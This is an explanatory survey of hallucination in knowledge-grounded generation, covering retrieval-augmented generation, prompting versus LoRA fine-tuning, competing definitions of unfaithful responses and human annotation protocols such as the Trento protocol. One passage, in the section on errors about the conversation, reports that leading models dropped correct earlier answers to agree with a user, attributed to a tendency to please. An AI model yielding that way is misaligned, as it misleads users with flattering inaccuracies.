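# Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Generation: Measuring Inconsistency with the Supplied Context under Prompting and Fine-Tuning

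## Generating from supplied text and adapting a model to do it

A language model is a program that takes in text, computes a probability for every possible next word, adds one word and repeats. Its developers first train it on a very large body of general text, which is called pre-training, and that alone lets it answer many questions. But people often want answers from a particular text, such as a company's manual or the conversation so far, so they put that text into the model's input and expect the response to keep to it. Researchers call this knowledge-grounded generation. The supplied context is all the text the model receives to answer from, including earlier conversation.

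Models do not always keep to the text they are given. In this setting, "hallucination" means a response that contradicts the supplied context or adds something the context does not support, even if the response is true. Developers can adapt a model to this task either by prompting it or by training it further on example responses. Published results differ on the central question of which method produces more hallucination of this kind.

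### What goes into the model

Much of the evidence comes from *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of written conversations between pairs of crowdworkers. One worker played a curious apprentice who could say anything, and the other played a wizard who could see Wikipedia passages that the apprentice could not. Before each reply, the wizard selected the sentence most relevant to what they wanted to say, or an option for using none. A search program updated the passages at every turn, giving the wizard about 61 sentences to choose from. A dialogue system takes the wizard's role. The dataset contains 22,311 dialogues on 1,365 topics, and part of the test data covers 58 topics that never occur in the training data.

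The table shows how one of these conversations, about armadillos, might look as input to a model. The instruction is one that *Should We Fine-Tune or RAG?* (Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues, 2024) tried on this dataset.

| Segment | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Write a coherent continuation for the proposed conversation based on the additional Knowledge." |
| Knowledge passage | Armadillos are New World mammals. The name means "little armoured one" in Spanish. The nine-banded armadillo lives in North, Central and South America. |
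| Dialogue history | The wizard has praised armadillos; the apprentice has never seen one; the wizard has, at the zoo, and mentions what the name means. |
| Latest user turn | The apprentice asks whether armadillos are native to a Spanish-speaking part of the world. |

The human wizard answered yes and added that armadillos are most common in North, Central and South America. The Wikipedia sentence about those regions describes a single species, but the reply applies it to armadillos in general. Human replies can misstate their sources too, and a model trained on them may learn to do the same.

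Prompts vary in how strictly they require the response to rely on the passage. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), a test set of 110 conversations from IBM, uses a stricter instruction than the one above. The instruction limits the response to fewer than 150 words, requires it to be grounded in the documents, and provides a fixed sentence to use when the documents contain no answer.

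Whatever the wording, the model receives all the segments as one long string. It splits the string into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces the response one token at a time. If $x$ is the whole input, $y$ the response and $\theta$ the model's weights, meaning the numbers that training has set, then the probability of a response is

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

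where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Nothing in the formula marks the knowledge passage as binding. The passage is part of $x$ and shifts the probabilities, but so does every other segment, and so does everything that pre-training left in $\theta$.

### Where the knowledge passage comes from

A working product selects the passage automatically, usually with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). RAG has three steps.

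The first is to encode. Lewis and colleagues cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, and a neural network turned each chunk $z$ into a vector $\mathbf{d}(z)$, a long list of numbers. A second network turns the user's question $x$ into a vector $\mathbf{q}(x)$ of the same length. The second step is to find the nearest passages, those whose vectors best match the question's. In the original system the probability of choosing a passage grows with the inner product of the two vectors:

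$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\right).$$

Alghisi and colleagues measure the straight-line distance between vectors and keep the three closest documents. The last step is to add the retrieved text to the model's input. Lewis and colleagues pair the question with each passage separately and combine the resulting probabilities. Katsis and colleagues use a simpler method, putting five passages into one prompt.

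Conversation makes the search harder. After asking who runs Apple, a user may type only "its address?", which is a poor search query. Katsis and colleagues had a model rewrite such turns as standalone questions. This helped with every search method they tried, but not enough. The best method's top five results contained 89% of the relevant passages on the first turn of a conversation and 47% on later turns.

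*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes RAG as now the default for businesses whose models must answer from documents absent from the training data. Some systems now re-rank or compress the search results before generation. In "agentic" systems, which *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) distinguishes from RAG in the narrow sense, the model itself issues the searches. These additions do not guarantee more faithful answers, meaning answers that agree with the supplied context. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports tests of 450 configurations in which tuning a system for better retrieval could make its answers less faithful, and vice versa.

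A model given a passage can still answer from what it learned in training. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. This helps users who just want the right answer, but it is a problem for those who want answers only from the documents.

Experimenters can also skip the search and give the model the passage that a person has marked as the right one, which is called gold knowledge, as opposed to retrieved knowledge. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the gold knowledge for a turn is the sentence that the wizard clicked on. A model that receives a wrong passage and repeats it accurately is faithful, but the user still gets a bad answer. With gold knowledge, the search cannot be at fault, so any error comes from generation. Katsis and colleagues run their models in both conditions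 and in a third, where they mix the right passages with other search results to see how the noise affects the responses. The gold condition remains in use. In one track of SemEval-2026 Task 8, a public competition that builds on their test set, the organisers supply the reference passages along with the dialogue history, according to *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026).

The "gold" sentence is one person's choice among some 61 sentences, several of which might have served. The best selection model that Dinan and colleagues trained picked the wizard's exact sentence about a quarter of the time on familiar topics. Alghisi and colleagues' search program also seldom found the exact sentence, but more than 69% of the time it returned one from the same paragraph. Some retrievals counted as wrong are therefore probably good enough to answer from.

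### Prompting and fine-tuning

Steering a model through its prompt is called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, set out the vocabulary. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no examples, while a few-shot prompt also includes worked examples, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. A few-shot prompt for the armadillo conversation would open with other conversations, each with its passage and a good reply. The model's weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while the text remains in the input. Despite the word "learning", the paper leaves open whether the model learns anything new from the examples or only recognises a pattern from its training.

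The choice, order and relevance of the examples in a prompt can change few-shot performance substantially, as *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Alghisi and colleagues used only instructions, without examples. They tried three instructions for each type of dialogue, one of them blank, and kept the one that did best on held-out data. Their "in-context learning" results therefore apply to short, zero-shot prompts, and a longer or stricter prompt might give different results.

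Fine-tuning changes the weights. The developer collects a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of pairs, each consisting of an input $x$ and an example response $y$, and adjusts $\theta$ to make the example responses more probable. In practice this means minimising the next-word loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{Z}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each token in an example response adds to the sum, by about 0.7 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Training therefore corrects the model most strongly on tokens to which it gave low probability. In Alghisi and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned models receive no instruction and learn the task only from the examples.

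The loss measures only how well the model predicts the example responses and has no term for agreement with the knowledge passage, so training on responses that stray from their passages makes the model more likely to stray too. This is a concern with Wizard of Wikipedia because Dinan and colleagues told the wizards to be engaging and not to parrot the text. The wizards' turns mix facts with personal feelings that no Wikipedia passage could support.

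Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which has since become the standard approach for large models according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). A model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and trains two thin matrices beside it:

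$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

Here $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times k$, the rank $r$ is a small number and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 32, the setting Alghisi and colleagues chose, trains 262,144, or 1.6% as many. $B$ starts as all zeros, so training begins from the original model. After training, the developer can add the product $BA$ into $W_0$, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

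How closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning is not quite settled. Hu and colleagues found it as good or better on the models they tried, including GPT-3. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites worse results, including an average shortfall of about two points across more than 100 tasks on a smaller model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* partly reconciles these findings. In its experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets when applied to all of the model's layers, but did worse when the data exceeded what its small matrices could hold. Wizard of Wikipedia, with 166,787 training utterances, is probably small enough for LoRA to match full fine-tuning. But Thinking Machines measured prediction loss and success at mathematics, not faithfulness to a passage, so the equivalence may not carry over.

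### Four kinds of dialogue

The two ways of adapting a model may suit some tasks better than others, and Alghisi and colleagues compare them in four settings. Open-domain chat is informal conversation about everyday matters with no knowledge passage, so the dialogue history is the only supplied context. In knowledge-grounded dialogue, for which they use Wizard of Wikipedia, the system converses while drawing facts from reference text. In task-oriented dialogue, the system helps a user with a task, such as booking a hotel, and can consult 2,900 frequently asked questions. In question answering, the system receives only a question, which in their data is about the plot of a book or film, and a summary that contains the answer.

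Retrieval changes a model's input, while fine-tuning changes its weights, so developers can combine them, although the title *Should We Fine-Tune or RAG?* suggests a choice between the two. Both prompted and fine-tuned models can use retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues' original system combined the methods by fine-tuning the generator together with the network that encodes the question. Developers can also fine-tune a model to use retrieved text well by training it on questions that come with one relevant document and several irrelevant ones, a method *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as RAFT.

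Outside open-domain chat, Alghisi and colleagues test the prompted and fine-tuned versions of each model with no knowledge, with retrieved knowledge and with gold knowledge. If they had only compared a prompted model with retrieval to a fine-tuned model without it, we could not tell whether a difference in hallucination came from the training or from the missing passages.

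## What counts as a hallucination when the context is given

Researchers roughly agree that a hallucination in this setting is a response that departs from the supplied context, but they differ on what counts as a departure. A reply that counts as a hallucination in one study may be acceptable in another, so a reported rate means little without the study's definition.

An example shows where the definitions differ. A user who has told a model that she lives in Lyon asks when the Eiffel Tower opened. The model also receives a one-sentence knowledge passage: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and is 330 metres tall." It might give any of these six replies.

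| Kind of reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Faithful | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. |
| Wrong date | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. |
| True but unsupported | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 for the World's Fair. |
| Wrong home city | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. You live in Paris, so it is close to you. |
| Generic | Happy to help with that! |
| Off the question | The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall. |

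The tower did open for the World's Fair of 1889, but the passage contains nothing about the fair.

### Contradictions and unsupported additions

Many papers divide hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied these terms to model-written one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They counted any span of words that the article did not support as a hallucination, except paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented material from the article and extrinsic if it added material from elsewhere.

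*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefines them by whether the output contradicts the source. Intrinsic output does, while extrinsic output adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. The plainer names "contradiction" and "unsupported addition" fit these definitions.

The two versions often agree, but not always. One of the BBC articles was about Zac Goldsmith, who was running for mayor of London with Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. A model's summary called Khan a former mayor. Maynez and colleagues label this intrinsic because the words come from the article. For Ji and colleagues it would be extrinsic, because the article neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Another summary garbled the candidate's name as "Zac Goldwin". Maynez and colleagues count this as extrinsic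 because the name isn't in the article, but it conflicts with the article and so seems intrinsic under Ji and colleagues' version. The same is true of the wrong date for the Eiffel Tower, since 1899 is not in the passage and also contradicts it. Rates of "intrinsic hallucination" from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same version.

Even the test of contradiction leaves some cases unclear. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a passage lists the tennis players Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, and the model says it likes "Roger Nadal". They call this error intrinsic, though nothing in the passage rules out a player of that name. In a pilot reported in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) tried to separate contradictions, relevant but unsupported statements, and off-topic statements. They found the boundaries hard to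 define and annotate, so they merged all three into one class. This loses information that a user might care about, since the date "1899" is false while the statement about the World's Fair is true.

### Faithfulness and factuality

The World's Fair reply is a hallucination only if we judge it against the passage rather than the world. Ji and colleagues, following Maynez and colleagues, call agreement with the source "faithfulness" and agreement with world knowledge "factuality". But Ji and colleagues also cite a paper on summaries that treats the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing.

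A reply can also be faithful and false, as when a model accurately repeats a passage that misprints the opening year as 1898. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIVIA+, a test set of answers that models gave from documents, some of them very long. Its guidelines require annotators to accept an answer that the article supports, even if it is clearly wrong by common knowledge.

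Chen and colleagues also point out that when the source is accurate, every false statement is unfaithful, because accurate text cannot support a false statement. Some unfaithful statements are still true, however. With reliable documents, a strict check for faithfulness will therefore catch the falsehoods but also flag true additions.

Maynez and colleagues think it is sometimes too strict to limit summaries to the source, and argue that summaries may draw on background knowledge if the result is better and factually correct. One model, for instance, correctly added that the London election was in 2016, as did the journalist who wrote the original summary. But more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were wrong. They tested models from 2020 and earlier, and newer models contain much more factual knowledge, so the error rate is probably lower now. The better argument for strictness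 is that a reader who has only the passage cannot check such additions, however often they turn out to be true.

Some widely quoted hallucination figures measure factuality alone. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, is "closed-book", meaning that the model gets a question and no passage. A sample prompt in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asks for the year in which a philosopher introduced a certain phrase, and it includes the advice that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. The test's hallucination rate is

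$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a},$$

where $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, $p$ the number of partly correct ones and $a$ the number of times the model abstained. Correct answers do not enter the formula. Take a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Its rate is 50%. A second model that gets 90 right, gets 9 wrong and abstains once has a rate of 90%, though it makes fewer than half as many errors. The rate shows how readily a model guesses when it does not know.

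In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That does not mean that 59% of the model's answers were wrong, and it is weak evidence of whether the model would keep to a passage about the Eiffel Tower. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score for the same test, based on the numbers of right and wrong answers. According to its *All evaluations* page, the score runs from −100 to 100 and carries no penalty for refusing.

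### Support as the test

Instead of sorting errors, one can define the good case and treat everything else as a failure. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, did this with a standard they call Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence $s$ appears in a context $c$, which consists of the preceding conversation and the time $t$. The sentence meets the standard if four conditions hold:

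1. The system provides, along with $s$, a set of parts $P$ of some body of text, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia.
2. A reader can tell what $s$ means in the context $c$.
3. The full meaning of $s$, written $E(c, s)$, is a declarative sentence that a reader can understand without the conversation.
4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to $P$, $E(c, s)$".

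The full meaning, or "explicature", is a paraphrase that is true in the same circumstances as the original. If the model answers just "1889", the explicature is "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889". This is true according to the passage, so the answer passes. If the model answers "It was 25", nobody can tell what "it" refers to, so the answer fails without being checked against the passage.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether the source is correct, and they leave its quality and the relevance of the answer to other measures. Questions cannot meet the third condition, so "Did you know that it is 330 metres tall?" falls outside the definition, even though it presupposes a checkable fact. The authors left such cases for later work.

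Dziri and colleagues adapted the standard to conversation in a test set called BEGIN, which has three classes of response. A fully attributable response conveys only information that the passage supports. A response is not attributable if it contains any information that one cannot verify from the passage, even if the information is true. A generic response is vague enough to fit many conversations, such as "Hello there!". Dziri and colleagues added the generic class so that a measure would not penalize ordinary acknowledgements as heavily as misleading statements.

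A reply can be supported by the passage and still not answer the question, as when someone asks when a tower opened and the model gives its height. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) sort replies into five classes: entailment (full support), hallucination, partial hallucination, generic and uncooperative. An uncooperative reply is supported by the passage but breaks the norms of conversation, for example by ignoring what the other person asked. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 42% of the replies from CTRL, a version of the language model GPT-2 with added control signals that steer it towards its evidence, were uncooperative, compared with 8.5% of human replies. Most of CTRL's uncooperative replies copied large pieces of the passage without fitting them to the conversation. A definition that considers only support would count these replies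 as successes.

The annotators of TRIVIA+ label each sentence separately. Chen and colleagues define four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The sentence is consistent with the article, which supports it. | Faithful |
| Contradicted | The sentence directly conflicts with the article. | Unfaithful |
| Not Mentioned | The article neither confirms nor refutes the sentence. | Unfaithful |
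| Supplementary | The sentence does not pertain to the question, and no other label applies. | Faithful |

An example of a supplementary sentence is "The answer is based on my understanding of the article". A response takes the strictest label given to any of its sentences. In one example, a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg gives the right dates and correctly calls the battle a turning point, but the whole answer is labeled unfaithful because one sentence puts the casualties at over 50,000, a figure the article does not contain. Longer answers have more chances to fail under this rule, so a difference in hallucination rates between two models may be partly due to a difference in answer length.

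In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) break each reply into a still smaller unit, the single claim, whether stated or implied. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" becomes one claim about embroidery and another about what the speaker knew. They label supported claims as verified and the rest as contradicted, lacking evidence, out-of-scope (mostly opinions and personal experiences) or abstentions.

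The definitions give these labels to the six replies, with the passage standing in for the news article in the first row.

| Definition | Faithful | Wrong date | True but unsupported | Wrong home city | Generic | Off the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | No hallucination | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | No claim to check | No hallucination |
| Ji and colleagues | No hallucination | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | No claim to check | No hallucination |
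| Rashkin and colleagues (AIS) | Attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable | Attributable |
| Dziri and colleagues, 2021 (BEGIN) | Fully attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable | Generic | Fully attributable |
| Dziri and colleagues, 2022 | Entailment | Hallucination | Partial hallucination | Partial hallucination | Generic | Uncooperative |
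| Chen and colleagues (TRIVIA+) | Supported | Contradicted | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned | Supplementary | Supported |
| Lewis and colleagues (VISTA) | Verified | Contradicted | Lacking evidence | Lacking evidence | Out-of-scope | Verified |

Some of these cells are debatable. "Happy to help with that!" fails AIS on a strict reading, because nobody would say "According to the passage, the assistant is happy to help", but an annotator might reasonably decide that it contains no information that needs support. For replies with both good and bad parts, the VISTA row shows only the label of the bad part.

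### Passage, history or both

The reply with the wrong home city gets different labels under different definitions. It plainly contradicts what the user said, but it counts as a contradiction only under Ji and colleagues' definition, because they treat both the dialogue history and the external knowledge as sources in a dialogue system. Most of the other definitions compare a reply with the passage alone.

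Rashkin and colleagues show annotators the conversation only so they can work out what the reply means. In the BEGIN study, annotators saw the passage and just one previous turn. If the user had mentioned Lyon earlier than that, the annotators could not have known that Paris was wrong. TRIVIA+ has no multi-turn conversations.

Because AIS and BEGIN check only the passage, they cannot distinguish a response that recalls the user's words correctly from one that garbles them. Suppose the model had said "You live in Lyon, so you could take the train". This statement is correct, but it fails both measures just as the false one does, because the passage contains nothing about where the user lives. That may not matter for Rashkin and colleagues, who wanted to check statements about the external world, but it matters a great deal if someone uses the score to measure consistency with everything in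 the supplied context.

Other researchers record which part of the context a reply conflicts with. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes CI-ToD, a test for systems that help users with tasks. CI-ToD checks separately for conflicts with the user's latest query, the dialogue history and the knowledge base. The wrong date would then be a knowledge error and the wrong city a history error. This distinction is useful to developers because the two errors may need different fixes.

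### Errors about the conversation

Conflicts with the history come in two main forms. A model can misstate what the user said, or it can contradict its own earlier statements. Work on self-contradiction is older than the current use of the word "hallucination", and many papers still call it inconsistency. Ji and colleagues count it as intrinsic hallucination.

Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) formally define contradiction in dialogue in *I like fish, especially dolphins*. Given a list of utterances $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_n$, the label $y$ is 1 if the last utterance, $u_n$, contradicts any information in the earlier ones, and 0 otherwise. Ideally a detector also returns the positions of the earlier utterances that $u_n$ contradicts. In one of their examples, a chatbot describes itself as a stay-at-home mother and then, when the user asks how many children it has, says it has none yet. The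 reply is wrong only because it conflicts with the earlier turn, since there is no passage to check it against and no true answer about a chatbot's children.

This definition covers contradicting the user too, but the more robust of the two detectors that Nie and colleagues built does not. It computes

$$\hat{y} = \max\left\{ f(u_i, u_n) : u_i \in S \right\},$$

where $f$ is a model's estimate of the probability that two utterances conflict and $S$ contains only the earlier utterances of whoever spoke last. It would compare "You live in Paris" with the model's own previous turns and never with the user's remark about Lyon. A test for "dialogue contradiction" can therefore cover less than its name suggests.

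Later work has split these errors further. CDConv, a Chinese test set also described in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue*, separates contradictions within a sentence, confusion between the speakers' roles and contradictions of the conversation history. *MultiChallenge* (2025) tests whether a model abandons its earlier answer under mild pressure. In its example, a model has explained that a new e-reader must be registered after it connects to wifi. The user later suggests that, with the wifi connected, the only step left is to choose a book. Most of the leading models at the time agreed, even though the correct information was in the conversation. The paper attributes the error to a tendency to please the user.

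Misremembering the user becomes more likely when a system stores notes about her between conversations. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "memory hallucinations", which arise while the system stores, updates or retrieves such notes, from "generation hallucinations", which arise when the model writes its reply. In one of its examples, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made her reconsider her dislike of them, but the system records that she dislikes parrots. If a system wrongly noted that our user lives in Paris, and the model received only that note, "You live in Paris" would be faithful to the supplied context, but the user would still see a mistake, as she would if a search program returned the wrong passage.

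The history can also conflict with the passage. Suppose the model first said 1899 and, when asked again, says 1889. The new answer contradicts the earlier turn but agrees with the passage. A definition that requires consistency with every earlier turn would penalise the correction. Lewis and colleagues avoid this in VISTA by carrying forward only verified or out-of-scope claims. The false date never enters the record, so the correction doesn't conflict with it. But by default the record holds claims only from the assistant's turns, so it would not contain the user's statement about Lyon. The researchers therefore also tried giving the checker the full conversation, which made it much better at finding contradictions. One reason is that two claims may contradict each other only in context. "The assistant's brother lives out of town" and "The assistant's brother lives in the city" could be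 about two brothers, unless the conversation makes clear there is only one.

### Hard cases

Opinions and small talk are the most common replies that are hard to classify under any of these definitions. If the model adds "I think the tower is beautiful", no passage could support it. Both papers led by Dziri treat opinions as unsupported, and the later one labels them hallucinations. Ji and colleagues note that people tolerate more unsupported content of this kind in conversation than in a summary, because a dialogue system should be engaging as well as faithful.

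The choice has a large effect on the numbers. Lewis and colleagues had annotators label 888 claims from four older dialogue collections. Of the 470 claims they could not verify, 227 were out-of-scope, 213 lacked evidence, 22 were abstentions and only 8 were contradictions. If all 470 count as hallucinations, nearly half of the total is opinion and personal talk. Excluding the out-of-scope claims seems sensible, but the class is broad enough to include claims of personal experience. Both "I think it is beautiful" and "I climbed it last summer" would be excluded, although a user could take the second as fact and it is false when a language model generates it.

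Common knowledge is harder to settle by rule. The passage does not mention that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but few readers would want a reference for that. Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators to assume nothing beyond the text, yet they concede that some shared knowledge is unavoidable. Their example is a claim that the full "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The source gives the lengths of three films, and the annotator has to know that these make up the trilogy. The TRIVIA+ guidelines let annotators look up general terms and concepts, but not specific events, dates or people, or anything the question directly asks for. For example, an answer that correctly calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar is labelled Not Mentioned because the article gives only his surname and no title. Under this rule, a model could convert 330 metres into feet but could not mention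 the World's Fair.

Valid inference causes less disagreement, in principle. Maynez and colleagues exempt it, AIS allows arithmetic and multi-step reasoning, and the TRIVIA+ guidelines permit conclusions that an annotator can derive from the article. "The Eiffel Tower is more than a century old" follows from the passage and today's date, which is why AIS includes time in the context. A wrong date can also make an otherwise supported statement false. In one TRIVIA+ example, the answer gives a bank's share price for "today, August 08, 2024". The article gives the same price but is timestamped August 1, so the sentence is labeled Contradicted. In practice, it is hard to decide how many steps are too many, and annotators with different backgrounds will stop at different points.

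"I don't know when it opened" makes no claim about the tower. It counts as generic in BEGIN and as an abstention in VISTA, and it lowers the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience. None of the three distinguishes a justified refusal from an unjustified one, and this one is unjustified because the date is in the passage. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and be useless. For each TRIVIA+ response, Chen and colleagues also record whether the article can answer the question and whether the model declined to answer, which together show when a refusal was appropriate. The wording of a refusal also matters, because "The passage does not give the opening date" makes a false claim about the passage.

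Finally, two passages may conflict. Suppose the search program also returns an older page that gives the tower's height as 324 metres. "It is 330 metres tall" agrees with one page and contradicts the other. Under AIS, the answer passes if the system cites only the page that supports it, so a system can ignore evidence against its answer. Under the TRIVIA+ guidelines, annotators instead weigh the sources by authority and date, which would presumably favour 330 but still requires a judgement about the world. Annotators also have to notice the conflict. For *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), researchers used a language model to plant contradictions in sets of documents, and in one group of 40 examples with contradictions, human annotators spotted only 17. A reply that reports both heights and their sources would be faithful under almost any of the definitions, but few of them rate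 it above a reply that picks one.

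## How human annotators label inconsistent responses

To measure how often a model hallucinates, researchers usually have people read its responses and label them. The researchers must choose the annotators, the questions, how much text each label covers and what the annotators can see while they answer. They then reconcile the answers and turn them into a rate. The same responses can look good or bad depending on these choices.

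Published studies often omit even the wording of the question they ask annotators. Mousavi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2022) therefore released a complete, reusable procedure for judging dialogue responses in *Evaluation of Response Generation Models*. Alghisi and colleagues used this Trento protocol, named after the authors' university, in their 2024 comparison of prompting and fine-tuning.

### The Trento protocol step by step

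Annotators rate one turn of a conversation at a time, which catches contradictions and repetitions better than rating a whole dialogue after it ends. They judge each response on its own (an "absolute" judgement) instead of choosing between several, because Mousavi and colleagues worried that people who saw the rival responses would just pick the best one. One of the responses is the reply a human actually gave, which provides a reference point for the models' scores.

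Annotators answer four questions about each response:

| Dimension | Question, in brief | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | Is the response appropriate? | It makes sense and could naturally continue the dialogue. |
| Contextualization | Does it contain references to the context of the dialogue? | It refers to the context, explicitly or implicitly. |
| Listening | Is the speaker listening to the other person? | The speaker follows the dialogue attentively. |
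| Correctness | Is it grammatically correct? | It has no errors of grammar, structure or spelling and no repetition. |

Each question also has a negative answer and an "I don't know", so annotators don't have to guess about an ambiguous response. The screen shows the dialogue history on the left and the response on the right. Annotators answer one question for every response to a dialogue, one response at a time, before moving on to the next question. They therefore don't have to reread the history, though they can still compare the responses from memory.

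Mousavi and colleagues tried the protocol on two Italian language models, GePpeTto and iT5, which they had fine-tuned on conversations about events in people's lives. They tested each model with and without a written account of the event as supplied knowledge. Before the main study, three experts and three non-experts labelled five dialogues, and the researchers used their comments to revise the guidelines and interface.

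They then recruited native Italian speakers living in Italy through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks. Applicants needed at least 20 completed jobs and a 95% approval rate, and they had to label the five pilot dialogues as a test. To pass, they had to score above 0.21 against the internal annotators on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. This is a low threshold, but it matched the agreement among the internal non-experts. Of the 40 participants, 35 qualified. They were paid £4.67 for a batch of about ten dialogues, or £8 an hour if a batch took the expected 35 minutes. Batches took 45 minutes on average, so the actual wage was about £6.20 an hour.

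The main study used 42 dialogue histories. Seven people judged each response, and the majority decided its label. Of the 42 human replies, 41 were labeled contextualized. With the written account, iT5's contextualized responses rose from 31 to 34, and GePpeTto's fell from 29 to 24. These differences are small, since one response accounts for 2.4 percentage points.

The results also depend on how one counts the votes. With the account, GePpeTto's contextualization score fell from 69% to 57% by majority vote, but only from 57% to 55% as a share of all 294 individual votes. A majority vote counts a response as a full success even if only four of seven people accept it, so a few changed votes can move the result a lot.

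### How a response gets the label "Hallucination"

Annotators answer four questions, none of which is about hallucination. If an annotator answers "Not Contextualized", the interface shows two possible reasons: the response is generic or makes no reference to what has been said, or it is inconsistent with the information in the dialogue. The annotator can tick either or both and add a comment. Annotators never see the word "Hallucination", which is the researchers' label for the second reason in their analysis.

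Suppose a user writes that she argued with her sister about money at Sunday dinner, and the model replies, "Arguing with your brother about money must have spoiled your Sunday." The reply mentions the argument, the money and the day, so an annotator who takes the question literally will answer "Contextualized". The interface then doesn't ask for an explanation, so the annotation doesn't record that the model got the sibling wrong.

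Another annotator might choose "Not Contextualized", whose definition includes references that are incoherent with the dialogue. A third could reasonably answer "I don't know", which covers responses that mix good references with unclear or irrelevant ones and leads only to a text box. Annotators might also mark the reply as inappropriate, but the ready-made explanation for that choice is incoherence.

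The protocol therefore probably misses some contradictions in replies that otherwise suit the conversation. This could distort comparisons between models, because a model that follows the conversation closely makes more specific references than a vaguer one and so has more chances to get one wrong. The share of responses labeled "Not Contextualized" can't be used as a hallucination rate, because it includes generic responses.

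The published hallucination figures are also easy to misread because they are percentages of "Not Contextualized" votes, not of all votes. Annotators attributed 45% of these votes to inconsistency when iT5 did not receive the written account, and 52% when it did. But votes other than "Contextualized" made up only 29% of all votes without the account and 28% with it. Hallucination therefore accounted for at most about 13% of all votes without the account and at most about 15% with it.

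Part of the rise may come from annotators labelling correct details as hallucinations. According to the paper's description of the interface, they saw the dialogue but not the written account, so a detail that the model had correctly taken from the account could have looked invented.

### Asking first about unsupported information

Dziri and colleagues, in their 2022 study of Wizard of Wikipedia and two similar datasets, put the question about hallucination first. Their crowdworkers read the knowledge passage and the conversation, then say whether the reply contains any information that the passage does not support, including opinions and feelings. What comes next depends on the answer:

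| Unsupported information? | Follow-up questions | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | What kind is it (experience, opinion, feeling, fact, advice)? Does the reply also contain supported information? | Hallucination, partial hallucination |
| No | Is the reply faithful or generic? If faithful, does it cooperate with the other speaker? | Entailment, generic, uncooperative |

Annotators can use this question to flag a reply that has even a single unsupported detail. The follow-up question about the kind of information is also useful because readers who don't mind opinions can recalculate the rate without counting them.

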